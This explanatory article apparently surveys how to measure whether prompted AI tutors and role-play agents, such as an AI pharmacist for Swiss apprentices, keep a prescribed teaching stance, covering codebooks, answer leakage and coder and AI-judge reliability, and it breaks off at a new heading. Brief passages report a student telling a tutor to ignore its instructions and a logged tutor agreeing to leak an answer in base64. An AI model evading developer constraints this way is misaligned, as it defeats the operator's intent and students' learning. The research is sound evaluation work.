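# How well prompted AI role-players keep a teaching stance, and how to measure it

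## What it means for an AI role-player to keep a teaching stance

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play a maths tutor, a hospital doctor or a pharmacist when given a few paragraphs of instructions. The instructions can also specify how the character should teach, such as by asking questions or leading the student through a checklist. Education researchers call such characters pedagogical agents. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) found 52 studies of them from November 2022 to January 2025, on subjects from primary-school astronomy to anatomy. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single prompt is now enough to build a fluent tutor, and that systems like Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. Whether such a character keeps teaching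 the way its instructions specify is a question about its behaviour, which can be measured.

*Structuring versus Problematizing* (Güreş, Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for apprentice pharmacy technicians in Switzerland in which a father is worried about his six-month-old baby, who has diarrhoea. The possible causes are teething, a viral infection, a change of diet and the mother's medication, and the change of diet is the most likely. The apprentice questions the father and can discuss the case with a pharmacist played by a language model. The apprentice might type, "Is it the new diet that causes the diarrhoea?"

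Three made-up replies show the range. The pharmacist could give a direct answer: "Yes, most likely. The other causes fit less well." A structuring reply might be: "The diet is one possibility. So far you have asked about the symptoms and how severe they are, but not how long they have lasted or whether the baby has allergies. Ask the father about those two, and then we'll take the causes one by one." A problematizing reply might be: "What makes you suspect the diet? If it were a virus instead, what would you expect the father to have told you?"

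All of these are polite, on topic and medically sound. They differ in how much of the work they leave to the apprentice, and the direct answer leaves none. Structuring and problematizing are both forms of *scaffolding*, temporary support that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. Structuring breaks the task into steps, directs attention and tracks progress, while problematizing makes the learner explain, decide and face gaps in their reasoning. Both divide into finer categories, which matter when counting how often each is used.

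The pharmacist is a *role-play agent*, a language model instructed to speak as a particular character or professional. Its instructions are in the *system prompt*, text the model receives before the conversation starts and the student usually never sees. One part of the prompt describes the character, and another sets the *pedagogical stance*, which is how the character should teach. Research on role-play has mostly focused on the character. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines such agents by their ability to simulate character traits, linguistic styles and decision-making preferences. An agent could do well on all three and still ignore its teaching instructions, as when it sounds like a pharmacist but gives diagnoses.

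A teaching stance can be measured by utterance, turn or session. An *utterance* is the smallest coded unit of speech, often one sentence. A *turn* is everything one speaker says before the other speaks, and a *session* is one whole conversation between a learner and the agent. The structuring reply above is one turn of three utterances. The choice of unit can change the result. If the pharmacist replies, "What makes you suspect the diet? Nothing else fits nearly as well," one of the two utterances is problematizing, but the turn as a whole gives away the answer, and the apprentice has it for the rest of the session.

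### Why the stance may not hold

A model with no prescribed stance falls back on its *default behaviour*. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to students on a university AI course in 2024 and 2025. The entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Of the replies, 55.2% gave a complete solution, 40.3% explained an approach, 2.0% invited the student to reason or try something, and 0.3% gave a hint. The true share of complete solutions is probably higher, because in a hand-labelled sample of 300 the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations 57 times and explanations for solutions only 9 times. The data come from one course with programming assignments and a model that is weak by current standards, so the exact figures won't carry over to other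 settings, but they give an idea of how far a Socratic prompt may have to move a model.

Models tend to give answers by default because companies train them to be helpful, and in most conversations that means answering. The general principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, begin with maximizing helpfulness and freedom for users. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a collection of expert-level writing tasks that includes a tutoring task, notes that training often gives priority to immediate assistance, which conflicts with the basic teaching strategy of guiding students through a problem without revealing the answer.

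OpenAI has used an example of this since the first draft of its Model Spec, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). A developer sets the model up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and asks it to give only hints, never the full solution. The student has to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres, and tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the tutor says the description has to be turned into an equation and asks the student how to do that. In the reply that counts as a violation, the tutor starts by calling the width *w* and then moves on to the length. This is already *answer leakage*, in which the tutor reveals a result or key step that the student was supposed to find, even though the tutor hasn't yet given the answer.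 Once the student has *w*(*w* + 3) = 40, the rest is routine (5 metres by 8). Even the approved reply reveals that the student needs an equation. Withholding is therefore a matter of degree, and an instruction not to tell the student the answer leaves some room for argument about how much the tutor may reveal.

On paper, OpenAI's Model Spec settles the conflict by ranking the developer's instructions above the student's. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how often OpenAI models complied with the Spec on 596 prompts covering the whole document: 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The improvement since GPT-4o is a reason not to treat scores from 2024 models as a limit on newer ones. But the prompts were short conversations in simple, everyday situations, and only a few can have concerned tutoring. Guo and Wolfe list longer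 conversations and adversarial settings among their next steps, and a student who asks for the answer six times involves a bit of both.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Handing over a piece of code is the right kind of help for someone who has no wish to learn how to write it, but may not be for someone who has said they want to get better at programming. On this reading, a tutor that withholds an answer is still being helpful, because it serves the student's goal of learning. But both kinds of user can type exactly the same message. The system prompt may be the only sign that learning is the goal, and the student's own messages may, turn after turn, suggest that they just want the answer.

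Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, uses the term "refusal-under-knowledge" for a tutor's task of withholding an answer it could give at once. The tutor has to stay warm while refusing a frustrated student who knows it has the answer and asks for it outright. The answer is harmless, unlike the content withheld in a safety refusal. Pisan, who built a tutor for two university programming courses, argues that a prompt alone is not reliable here, because warmth, Socratic questions, secrecy and factual accuracy conflict when they are all required in one text. Pisan's system guards against evasions such as one from real logs, in which the model had agreed to supply the answer in base64, an encoding that turns readable text into a string of characters. Pisan cites a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly a thousand secondary-school students,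 in which an unguarded chatbot raised scores during practice but lowered them on a later exam taken without it. A Socratic version raised practice scores without lowering exam scores. A tutor that refuses too much also fails, because students then go back to an ordinary chatbot.

A teaching stance is also harder to keep in long sessions. According to *ArcANE* (2026), a study of whether role-play agents stay in character as a story moves on, researchers widely report that agents gradually lose their persona and produce generic replies even when they still have their instructions in context. The model may also lose part of the conversation, as OpenAI notes that ChatGPT truncates conversations that have grown too long to process. For a tutor, the generic reply is presumably the explaining and solving that Lee and colleagues counted. If so, tutors should explain and solve more as they lose their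 persona.

### Separation, adherence and stability

"Keeping the stance" covers several claims that need different evidence. *Separation* is how much behaviour differs between two prompt conditions. To measure it, one compares the pharmacist's replies under a structuring prompt with its replies under a problematizing prompt. *Adherence* is how closely behaviour matches what the prompt specifies. To measure it, one compares the replies with the text of the prompt, and a second group of sessions does not help. *Stability* is whether adherence lasts throughout a session. *Drift* is a systematic loss of adherence during a session.

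An AI role-player can show separation, meaning that it teaches differently under different prompts, without showing adherence, meaning that it follows the prompt it was given. Suppose an invented pharmacist has a problematizing prompt with two rules: reply only in questions, and never name a cause before the student does. The pharmacist asks the student for reasons in 10% of its utterances under the structuring prompt and 40% under the problematizing prompt. With thirty sessions per prompt, that difference would be easy to detect, and a paper could truthfully report that the prompts produced different teaching. Yet most of the pharmacist's utterances under the problematizing prompt are still explanations, and in two sessions out of three it brings up the diet before the student does.

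Now suppose the developer sets a pass mark of 80% and rewrites the prompt. In sessions with twenty pharmacist turns, the agent keeps both rules in seventeen, or 85%, so adherence is fine. Separation is fine too, because its replies are very different from those it gives under the structuring prompt. But the three bad turns are always the last three, when the student is tired and starts to push. The average doesn't show this pattern, since three slips scattered at random would also give 85%, without teaching students that persistence works. The average also depends on when the session stops. It would have been 100% after seventeen turns and, if the agent never recovered, 57% after thirty.

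Adherence to a rule can also occur without any separation, as when both prompts forbid naming the cause and the pharmacist obeys both. An agent that ignores its prompt from the first turn onwards shows no drift, because it has no adherence to lose.

Real data contain something close to separation without adherence. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which a user had assigned the model a role, and ran each one with and without the role on eight models. Both versions carried the same checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas in a cardiologist's guideline on heart failure. The role clearly changed what most of the models wrote. In the four Qwen models, for instance, the score for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points. Strict compliance with the constraints fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30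 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B gained almost no depth but still lost 17 and 30 points, so added depth alone can't explain the loss. A ban on commas is not a teaching rule, and these figures don't predict how a Socratic tutor will behave, but they do show that a large change in behaviour is poor evidence that a model is following the rest of its instructions.

Psychotherapy researchers face the same problem with human practitioners, because a trial of a therapy has to show that the therapists delivered it. They describe delivery in terms of adherence, differentiation and competence. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a review of trials for borderline personality disorder, defines differentiation as whether the treatments being compared differ along critical dimensions, which is the same as separation. (Some authors use the word for leaving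 out elements that don't belong to the treatment, which is closer to adherence.) Crane and Hecht (2018), in *Intervention Integrity in Mindfulness-Based Research*, stress that the three are related but do not presuppose each other. Human therapists also drift. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders*, on cognitive behavioural therapy for people who had been violent towards a partner, reports drift in both treatment groups despite supervision, fidelity checks and standardized training.

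### Correct answers and good teaching

An agent can keep its teaching stance and still be wrong. Güreş and colleagues wrote another case with the same four candidate causes, in which the mother's antibiotics are to blame. An AI pharmacist that steered an apprentice towards the diet in that case, using only well-formed questions, would score full marks for adherence but produce a wrong diagnosis. The direct answer in the original case is correct but clearly breaches a problematizing prompt. Ji and colleagues therefore score the accuracy of domain claims separately. On that measure, the role raised the largest Qwen model's score by 9 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by almost 5.

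Keeping a teaching stance is different from teaching well. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* compares adherence to selecting the right operation in surgery, and competence to performing it skilfully. "Why do you think so?" is a problematizing question in form, but it is useless if the student has just explained why. Even skilful questioning doesn't guarantee that the student learns. Adak and colleagues warn that keeping to a style or a limit on help is not evidence of benefit to the learner. Of the 88 tutoring studies they coded, 77 evaluated the teaching, while only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Crane and Hecht describe a weight-loss trial with a mindfulness component, in which the teacher with the weakest results appeared to follow the manual's timings most closely. The trial had only three teachers, and they don't claim to have established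 anything by it, but it is a reason to be wary of treating an adherence score as a measure of teaching quality.

### Who needs the measurement

Researchers who compare teaching styles first need separation between the styles. If students learn equally well from a structuring and a problematizing pharmacist, the styles may be equally good, or the two prompts may have produced much the same pharmacist. Researchers can't tell which without examining the replies. They also need adherence to the assigned styles, or they may find a real difference and attribute it to the wrong style.

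Developers often have only one prompt and want to know which of its instructions fails and at which turn. They have to check again whenever they change the wording or the underlying model. The model's default behaviour is a useful baseline for them. Lee and colleagues propose that a tutoring prompt meant to encourage student reasoning should produce a measurable shift away from that default, and they treat any effect on learning as a separate question.

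A school or teaching clinic choosing between products may not be able to see the system prompt. It can still write down the stance it wants and check each product against it, in sessions as long as its own students' sessions and with students who push for the answer. How stable the stance needs to be depends on the use. The Swiss apprentices consulted their pharmacist for about a minute at a time. An agent that drops the stance at the eighteenth turn might be good enough for visits that short, but not for an hour of homework help.

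## Turning a teaching stance into categories that can be counted

Measuring separation, adherence or stability starts with a *codebook*, a list of categories, definitions and examples that coders use to label utterances or turns. The first draft usually comes from a theory of teaching. Güreş and colleagues based their pharmacist codebook on a 2004 article by the learning scientist Brian Reiser, which divides scaffolding into structuring and problematizing. Each works through three mechanisms specific enough for a coder to look for in a single sentence.

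| Mechanism | What the tutor does | Example from the pharmacist codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing (structuring) | Breaks the task into steps and makes the plan explicit | "Have you already used LINDAFF to collect data?" |
| Focusing (structuring) | Points to what deserves attention now | "Could the baby's condition also play a role?" |
| Monitoring (structuring) | Shows progress and what is still open | "So far, you've covered about 66% of the checklist" |
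| Eliciting articulation (problematizing) | Has the learner explain their reasoning | "Why do you think her condition might be relevant?" |
| Eliciting decisions (problematizing) | Has the learner commit to a judgement | "Which cause seems most likely to you so far?" |
| Surfacing gaps and disagreements (problematizing) | Confronts the learner with an inconsistency | "You rated viral 'unlikely' due to no fever, then called it 'very likely'" |

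LINDAFF is a seven-item checklist for questioning clients about symptoms, widely used in Swiss vocational schools.

Each sentence also gets a second label for the diagnostic strategy it supports: working through the checklist, asking about other people involved (such as the mother and her medication), or generating possible causes. With both labels, a researcher can compare the mechanisms within one strategy, which helps with a possible confound. A checklist lends itself to structuring and a list of hypotheses to questioning, so two pharmacists could differ in their share of structuring only because one spent more time on the checklist.

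Two more categories cover sentences that fit none of the six mechanisms. One is for affirmations such as "Hmm interesting that you think that way", which coders would otherwise have to force into the nearest mechanism. The other is for pharmacist mistakes, and lists errors in monitoring, encouraging medical advice and replying to questions meant for the client. Güreş and colleagues' results also count revealing an answer too early as a mistake, although it isn't on that list. In a study of whether a tutor withholds answers, this would be the most important category and would need its own definition.

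### Borderline cases and piloting

Even with examples, many sentences could fit more than one category. The pharmacist codebook lists praise for considering where the symptoms are, plus a remark that this narrows down the problem, under focusing, and nearly the same two sentences under affirmations. It also lists a question about whether the apprentice has covered all of LINDAFF under eliciting articulation, and a close paraphrase under eliciting decisions. The overlap between the two questions doesn't affect the main comparison, since both mechanisms are problematizing, but the overlap in praise affects whether a sentence counts as structuring. A written rule would help, for instance that praise counts as focusing only if it directs attention to something the apprentice still has to do.

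In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind as short decision procedures. Their benchmark tests whether AI tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally, and it marks every tutor turn on five points, including answer leakage. For leakage, the coder first checks whether the student has already stated the content. If so, there is no leak. If not, the turn is a leak if the tutor revealed a result, value, concept or reasoning link that the student was meant to reach. A turn passes if it only asks a question, hints at a direction or narrows the scope. If the first two checks were reversed, a tutor would fail for repeating a student's correct answer.

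A pilot shows where such rules are missing. Güreş and colleagues had two raters code and discuss two complete conversations, then added clarifying examples to the codebook. The raters independently coded ten more conversations before one of them coded the rest. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops and revised their rubrics after each round of disagreements. Their pilot also changed the categories. They kept two similar-looking marks, one for breaking the problem into a sub-question and one for leaving the student with something to do, because the two varied independently. For example, a tutor can ask a good sub-question and then answer it in the same turn.

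Categories also have to separate the behaviours that distinguish one stance from another. Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, simulated a teacher and five students discussing classical Chinese poetry. They coded the teacher's behaviour as encouragement, guidance or summarization, with guidance covering questions, prompts and changes of topic. That may be enough for a study mainly about the students, but a structuring pharmacist and a problematizing one would both score high on guidance, so these codes would not distinguish them.

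### Sentences or whole turns

Suppose the apprentice reports that the baby has had diarrhoea for two days but no fever, and a pharmacist replies, "So far you have asked about symptoms and duration. Allergies and medical history are still open. What does the missing fever suggest to you?" The first two sentences are monitoring, which counts as structuring, and the third elicits articulation, which counts as problematizing. Coded by sentence, the reply is 67% structuring and 33% problematizing.

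If the pharmacist's reply is coded as one turn, it is 100% structuring when the majority of sentences decides the label, but 100% problematizing when the label depends on what the apprentice has to do next. Coders could also mark every function that occurs in the turn and count it once for each. None of these rules is wrong. The sentence shares describe how the pharmacist spends the reply, while the label based on the apprentice's next task is closer to what the apprentice will do. A figure such as "60% problematizing" is therefore of little use unless the paper also names the unit and the rule.

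The choice of unit can also favour one condition. In the sessions that Güreş and colleagues recorded, structuring produced longer turns than problematizing (32.8 words on average, against 27.3) but shorter sentences (11.2 words, against 15.5). A structuring turn therefore had about three sentences and a problematizing turn fewer than two, so a structuring turn adds more to a count of sentences. Splitting turns into utterances also requires a rule. One monitoring example in the codebook is a progress report that lists what the apprentice has and hasn't asked about, and it could count as one utterance or seven, depending on how the software treats list items.

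Whatever the unit of coding, coders need to see the dialogue around it. Lawrence Hall of Science's *Common Mistakes with Questioning* (2025), a guide for instructors, warns about questions that sound broad but are meant to draw out a particular answer. In its example, an instructor asks what might have made some holes in a piece of wood, and the students suggest a bird and an insect. The instructor then asks for an insect about the size of the holes, which shows that the first question was meant to have only one answer. A coder who saw only that first question could reasonably have coded it as open.

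### Questions that hand over the answer

Software can count a tutor's questions without any judgement, but the count alone doesn't show whether the teaching is Socratic. Zhao and colleagues record the share of tutor turns that contain a question mark, though they treat a high share as neither good nor bad. Two dialogues in *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) illustrate why that caution is justified.

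The first dialogue comes from a real eighth-grade class. The students have two points on a line, (0, 0) and (4, 1), and nobody answers when the teacher asks for the slope. The teacher then asks for the rise, mentioning that the line goes from 0 up to 1, and for the run, mentioning that it goes from 0 to 4. The students supply 1, 4, 0.25 and, for the intercept, 0, and the teacher puts the equation together. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle wrote the second dialogue to show how the same lesson could have gone. In it, the teacher asks what the students think of when they hear the word "slope", and they start from the steepness of two staircases they once measured and work towards dividing height by depth. Every teacher turn in the first dialogue contains a question mark, as do all but one in the second, so the first teacher would score as slightly more Socratic if we counted question marks.

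The terms for this difference come from the mathematics-education researcher Terry Wood. *Funnelling* means asking a series of questions that lead students along the teacher's own route to the answer, so the teacher does most of the thinking. *Focusing* means asking questions that follow from what students have said and make them explain it.

Data from science lessons taught by humans also suggest that the form of a question is a weak guide to its function. In *Enhancing Science Classroom Discourse Analysis through Joint Multi-Task Learning for Reasoning-Component Classification* (2026), about 68% of teachers' plain questions drew factual content from students and only 7.3% drew inferences, compared with about 15% for questions that came with feedback on a student's answer. Some of that gap may arise because students who are already reasoning give teachers more to follow up on.

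Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, turned the boundary between funnelling and focusing into a scoring rule. They trained tutoring models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want, and needed to penalize tutors that gave away the solution. A dialogue fails if the tutor states the final answer before the student has, or names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything. It also fails if the tutor lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic. They count a question that "names, presupposes, or performs the key step" as stating that step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" The student still has some algebra to do, but no longer has to see that factoring is the way forward.

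The rule allows the tutor to ask guiding questions, narrow the options, recap the student's own steps and, once the student has tried something, name a method. But the reply OpenAI approves in its garden example would probably fail, because the tutor mentions the need for an equation before the student has made any attempt.

Applied to the pharmacist, the rule would catch things that the mechanism labels miss. Güreş and colleagues give "How likely is the new diet the cause at this point?" as an example of eliciting articulation. That label is reasonable if the apprentice has already suggested the diet, but otherwise the pharmacist has just named the most likely cause in the form of a question. Only the earlier turns can show which case applies.

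Studies also define leakage differently. Macina and colleagues let a tutor demonstrate the method on another problem. Zhao and colleagues did most of their coding with an *AI judge*, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies. They instructed it to count a worked example as a leak if it had the same structure as the target problem. The same tutor turn could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so leakage rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

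A leakage rule also does not suit every stance. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle acknowledge that the funnelling teacher might have been scaffolding, by modelling questions that students should learn to ask themselves. For that to work, the teacher would have to discuss the purpose of the questions with the class and gradually withdraw them. A structuring prompt may ask the tutor to lead students step by step in this way. Scoring this as leakage would then measure the coder's preference for problematizing rather than the tutor's adherence to the prompt.

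### What the different instruments can detect

The share of utterances in each category describes a teaching style most fully and is useful for comparing two prompts. Some evidence from human teachers suggests that such counts are informative. In *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022), a collection of elementary maths lessons, classifiers' turn-level predictions of teaching moves correlated significantly with observers' scores and with value-added scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results.

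Shares can also show changes that a count of violations misses. The largest model that Macina and colleagues trained gave away the solution in 9% of test dialogues both before and after training. But on a separate set of tutoring situations, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of its moves, and requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. A single damaging sentence, however, barely changes the shares. A pharmacist who asks 49 good questions and then says that it's the diet still scores 98% for problematizing. Shares also have no pass mark, since Reiser's mechanisms don't imply a particular percentage for a problematizing tutor.

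A yes-or-no violation mark on each turn catches the announcement. Because the marks are independent, the same turn can also earn credit for something else. In the rubric of Zhao and colleagues, a turn can be both scaffolded and leaking, as when a tutor sets a concrete sub-task but reveals part of the solution. However, a tutor can avoid violations by doing very little, such as only saying "Try breaking this down step by step." In an extreme case reported by Macina and colleagues, a small untrained model used up its length limit on hidden reasoning so often that 70% of its turns reached the student empty. Its leakage rate was 17%, against 31% after training, but they reject the comparison because an empty turn cannot leak. Unless coders grade severity, a small hint and a full solution also get the same mark.

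Conditional rules have the form "in situation S, do C". Two of the marks that Zhao and colleagues use are conditional. Coders judge whether the tutor recognized a mistake, and how tactfully it corrected the mistake, only if the student's previous turn contained one. All other turns are coded "not applicable" and left out of the calculation. If four of a tutor's twenty turns follow a mistake and the tutor recognizes three of the mistakes, the recognition score is 75%. Dividing by all twenty turns would give 15%, and the score would depend mostly on how often the student went wrong. Conditional rules come closest to how people write teaching instructions, because many good moves are only good at the right moment. However, they don't cover anything outside the listed situations, and a rare situation may come up only once or twice in a session.

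They also need a definition of S that everyone applies the same way. Macina and colleagues count proposing a method, writing a step, guessing or describing a dead end as an attempt, but not asking "how do I do this?" Zhao and colleagues gave their human annotators and their AI judge different definitions of a mistake. They told the annotators to count a student's uncertainty as a mistake if the student didn't commit to a conclusion, but told the judge not to count uncertainty alone. On those turns, the humans would score the tutor's response to a mistake, while the judge would mark the question as not applicable.

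Automatic leakage detectors can check every session instead of a sample. The simplest kind would search the tutor's turns for the answer. It would miss "20 + 4" in place of 24, which Zhao and colleagues count as a leak, and would flag a tutor for confirming an answer the student had already given. The AI judge that Macina and colleagues used in training is given the problem, the correct answer and the whole conversation. Its verdict comes from three votes, and it must quote an offending turn to fail a dialogue, so a human can check the decision. But it returns only one verdict per dialogue, so a tutor that slips once scores the same as one that gives hints throughout, and a pass doesn't mean that the tutor made the student reason.

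AI judges can also confuse form with function. In a chemistry dialogue that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the tutor asks whether the student can recall why a fluid is called "supercritical" and immediately adds that it has to do with passing a critical point. The judge credited the turn with a sub-question and with leaving the student something to do, even though its instructions exclude questions that the tutor answers in the same turn. The human coders credited it with neither. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge reacted to the question mark and the words "Can you recall".

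### A short exchange, coded in full

The invented reply about the missing fever can start a complete example. In it, the pharmacist's prompt asks for problematizing and contains two rules: never name a cause before the apprentice does, and ask for reasons whenever the apprentice accepts or rejects a cause. The apprentice answers the question about the fever with "So it's probably not a virus." The pharmacist praises this and asks about a new purée that the apprentice has not mentioned. The apprentice replies, "Yes, I think so." The full example has eight utterances, five of them the pharmacist's.

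| Pharmacist's sentence | Mechanism | Strategy | Names a cause first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So far you have asked about symptoms and duration." | Monitoring | Checklist | No |
| "Allergies and medical history are still open." | Monitoring | Checklist | No |
| "What does the missing fever suggest to you?" | Eliciting articulation | Possible causes | No |
| "That's a sensible inference." | Affirmation | None | No |
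| "Could the new purée he started on Monday explain it?" | Focusing | Possible causes | Yes |

Of the pharmacist's sentences, 60% are structuring, 20% problematizing and 20% affirming. The last sentence's label, focusing, is debatable. The question resembles "Could the baby's condition also play a role?", which the codebookים labels as focusing, but it also resembles the question about the new diet, which Güreş and colleagues treat as eliciting articulation. A coder who followed the second example would get 40% structuring and 40% problematizing, so in an exchange this short, one borderline sentence decides whether the pharmacist mostly structures.

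The other instruments give very different results. Both of the pharmacist's turns contain a question, so the question rate is 100%. One of the two turns breaks the rule against naming a cause. The rule about asking for reasons applies once, when the apprentice rejects the virus, and the pharmacist doesn't follow it, so the score is 0 out of 1. A leakage detector using the rule from *The Assistance Dilemma* should fail the whole conversation and quote the purée question.

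Güreş and colleagues also code the student's sentences as correct or incorrect, and as active (short replies or repeated facts), constructive (new ideas) or interactive (new ideas that build on the pharmacist's). The apprentice's report of the symptoms is active, and ruling out the virus is interactive because it builds on the pharmacist's question. "Yes, I think so" is active, and it is correct because the diet is the most likely cause, so the apprentice gets credit for a cause that the pharmacist supplied.

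## How far human coders and AI judges can be trusted

One borderline sentence determined whether the invented pharmacist mostly structured. In a study with hundreds of sessions, coders make thousands of such choices, and two careful people using the same codebook will make some of them differently. Trusting a difference between two prompts requires knowing how often the labels are wrong, and whether they are wrong equally often under both.

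### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check is to have two people label the same utterances independently. For example, they might each sort 100 of the pharmacist's utterances into structuring and problematizing.

| | B: structuring | B: problematizing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: structuring | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A: problematizing | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.80. But they would agree on many even if they guessed. Each coder uses the structuring label 60% of the time. If both handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on structuring in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and on problematizing in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders fill:

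κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Opinions differ on what counts as a good kappa. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of labelling tutors' moves with language models, cites one scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and a stricter one that calls 0.80 to 0.90 "strong". Neither scale depends on what the labels are for. The two coders above report the same share of structuring, 60%, because their disagreements cancel out. That may be fine for a researcher who only needs the share, but one disputed label in five is a lot for a developer who wants to know which turn broke a rule.

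Kappas from different codebooks are hard to compare because kappa also depends on the number of categories. The coders in *TACT* (2026), a project on AI tutors for learners of English, agreed on 76% of tutor strategies, slightly less often than the pair above, yet their kappa was 0.71. Chance agreement, calculated from those two figures, was only about 0.18 because the labels were spread over more categories.

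A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are right. Two coders who both label every question as problematizing will agree perfectly, even on questions that reveal the answer.

### Rare categories

Under a Socratic prompt, the most important utterances may be the few that give away the answer. Overall kappa can look acceptable even when coders hardly agree on these.

Suppose the coders now label 200 utterances and have a third category, "gives away the answer". They agree on 100 structuring and 80 problematizing utterances, and on another ten, one coder chooses structuring and the other problematizing. Each coder marks six utterances as giving away the answer, but they agree on only two, and each labels the other's remaining four as problematizing. Overall agreement is 91% and kappa is 0.83, which is strong even on the stricter scale. But kappa for the third category against the other two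 combined is 0.31. Raw agreement on that category is still 96%, because both coders leave 190 utterances unmarked. Both would also report the same leakage rate, 3%, even though they marked mostly different utterances.

Real codebooks have the same problem. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026), on conversations between language learners and a chatbot, reports human agreement for each code. Kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 and was below 0.60 for three codes.

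Random sampling makes this worse, because a rare behaviour hardly appears in the validation sample. Lee and colleagues classified GPT-4o-mini replies in which hints were so rare that a random sample of 300 would contain about one, too few to estimate an error rate. They therefore advise caution with their figures for the low-assistance levels, which are the levels a Socratic prompt is supposed to increase.

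### What coding errors do to a comparison

Two error rates are more useful than kappa for working out the damage. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly problematizing utterances that the coder labels as problematizing. *Specificity* is the share of all other utterances that the coder correctly labels as something else. If the true share of problematizing utterances is *p*, then on average:

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

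*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for AI judges, but it applies just as well to human coders, provided there is a right answer to compare their codes with.

A coder with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 will understate the difference between two prompts. If 60% of the pharmacist's utterances under the problematizing prompt are truly problematizing, the coder reports 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 59%. If the true share under the structuring prompt is 20%, the coder reports 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 33%. The true difference is 40 points, but the reported difference is 26. When the error rates are the same under both prompts, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.65 here.

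This error is fairly harmless in a test of separation, because it makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. It can distort adherence scores, however, because they are compared with the prompt rather than with another set of labels. For example, if a tutor leaks in 2% of its turns, and a judge catches 90% of leaks but also flags 5% of clean turns, the judge will report a leakage rate of 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the turns it flags will be clean.

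Errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous. Suppose the true share of problematizing is 40% under both prompts. Under the structuring prompt, the coder has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and reports 38%. Under the problematizing prompt, the coder expects problematizing and codes doubtful sentences that way. Sensitivity rises to 0.95, specificity falls to 0.70, and the coder reports 56%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the coder. Similarly, if late turns are harder to code, coding errors can change over a session and look like drift.

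This is why coders should not know which prompt produced a reply. They may still guess, because a pharmacist who mostly asks questions is easy to recognize. The replies themselves can also make errors more common under one prompt than another. The AI judge that Zhao and colleagues used gave a chemistry tutor credit for a question the tutor had answered itself, and a prompt that produces more questions gives such a judge more chances to make this mistake. Researchers therefore have to measure error rates separately for each condition.

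*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an AI judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values) that was entirely negative. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind. A correction based on human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by too much, at 14.9 points. The study used exam answers rather than tutoring, but a comparison of two prompts has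 the same structure.

### AI judges and tutor moves

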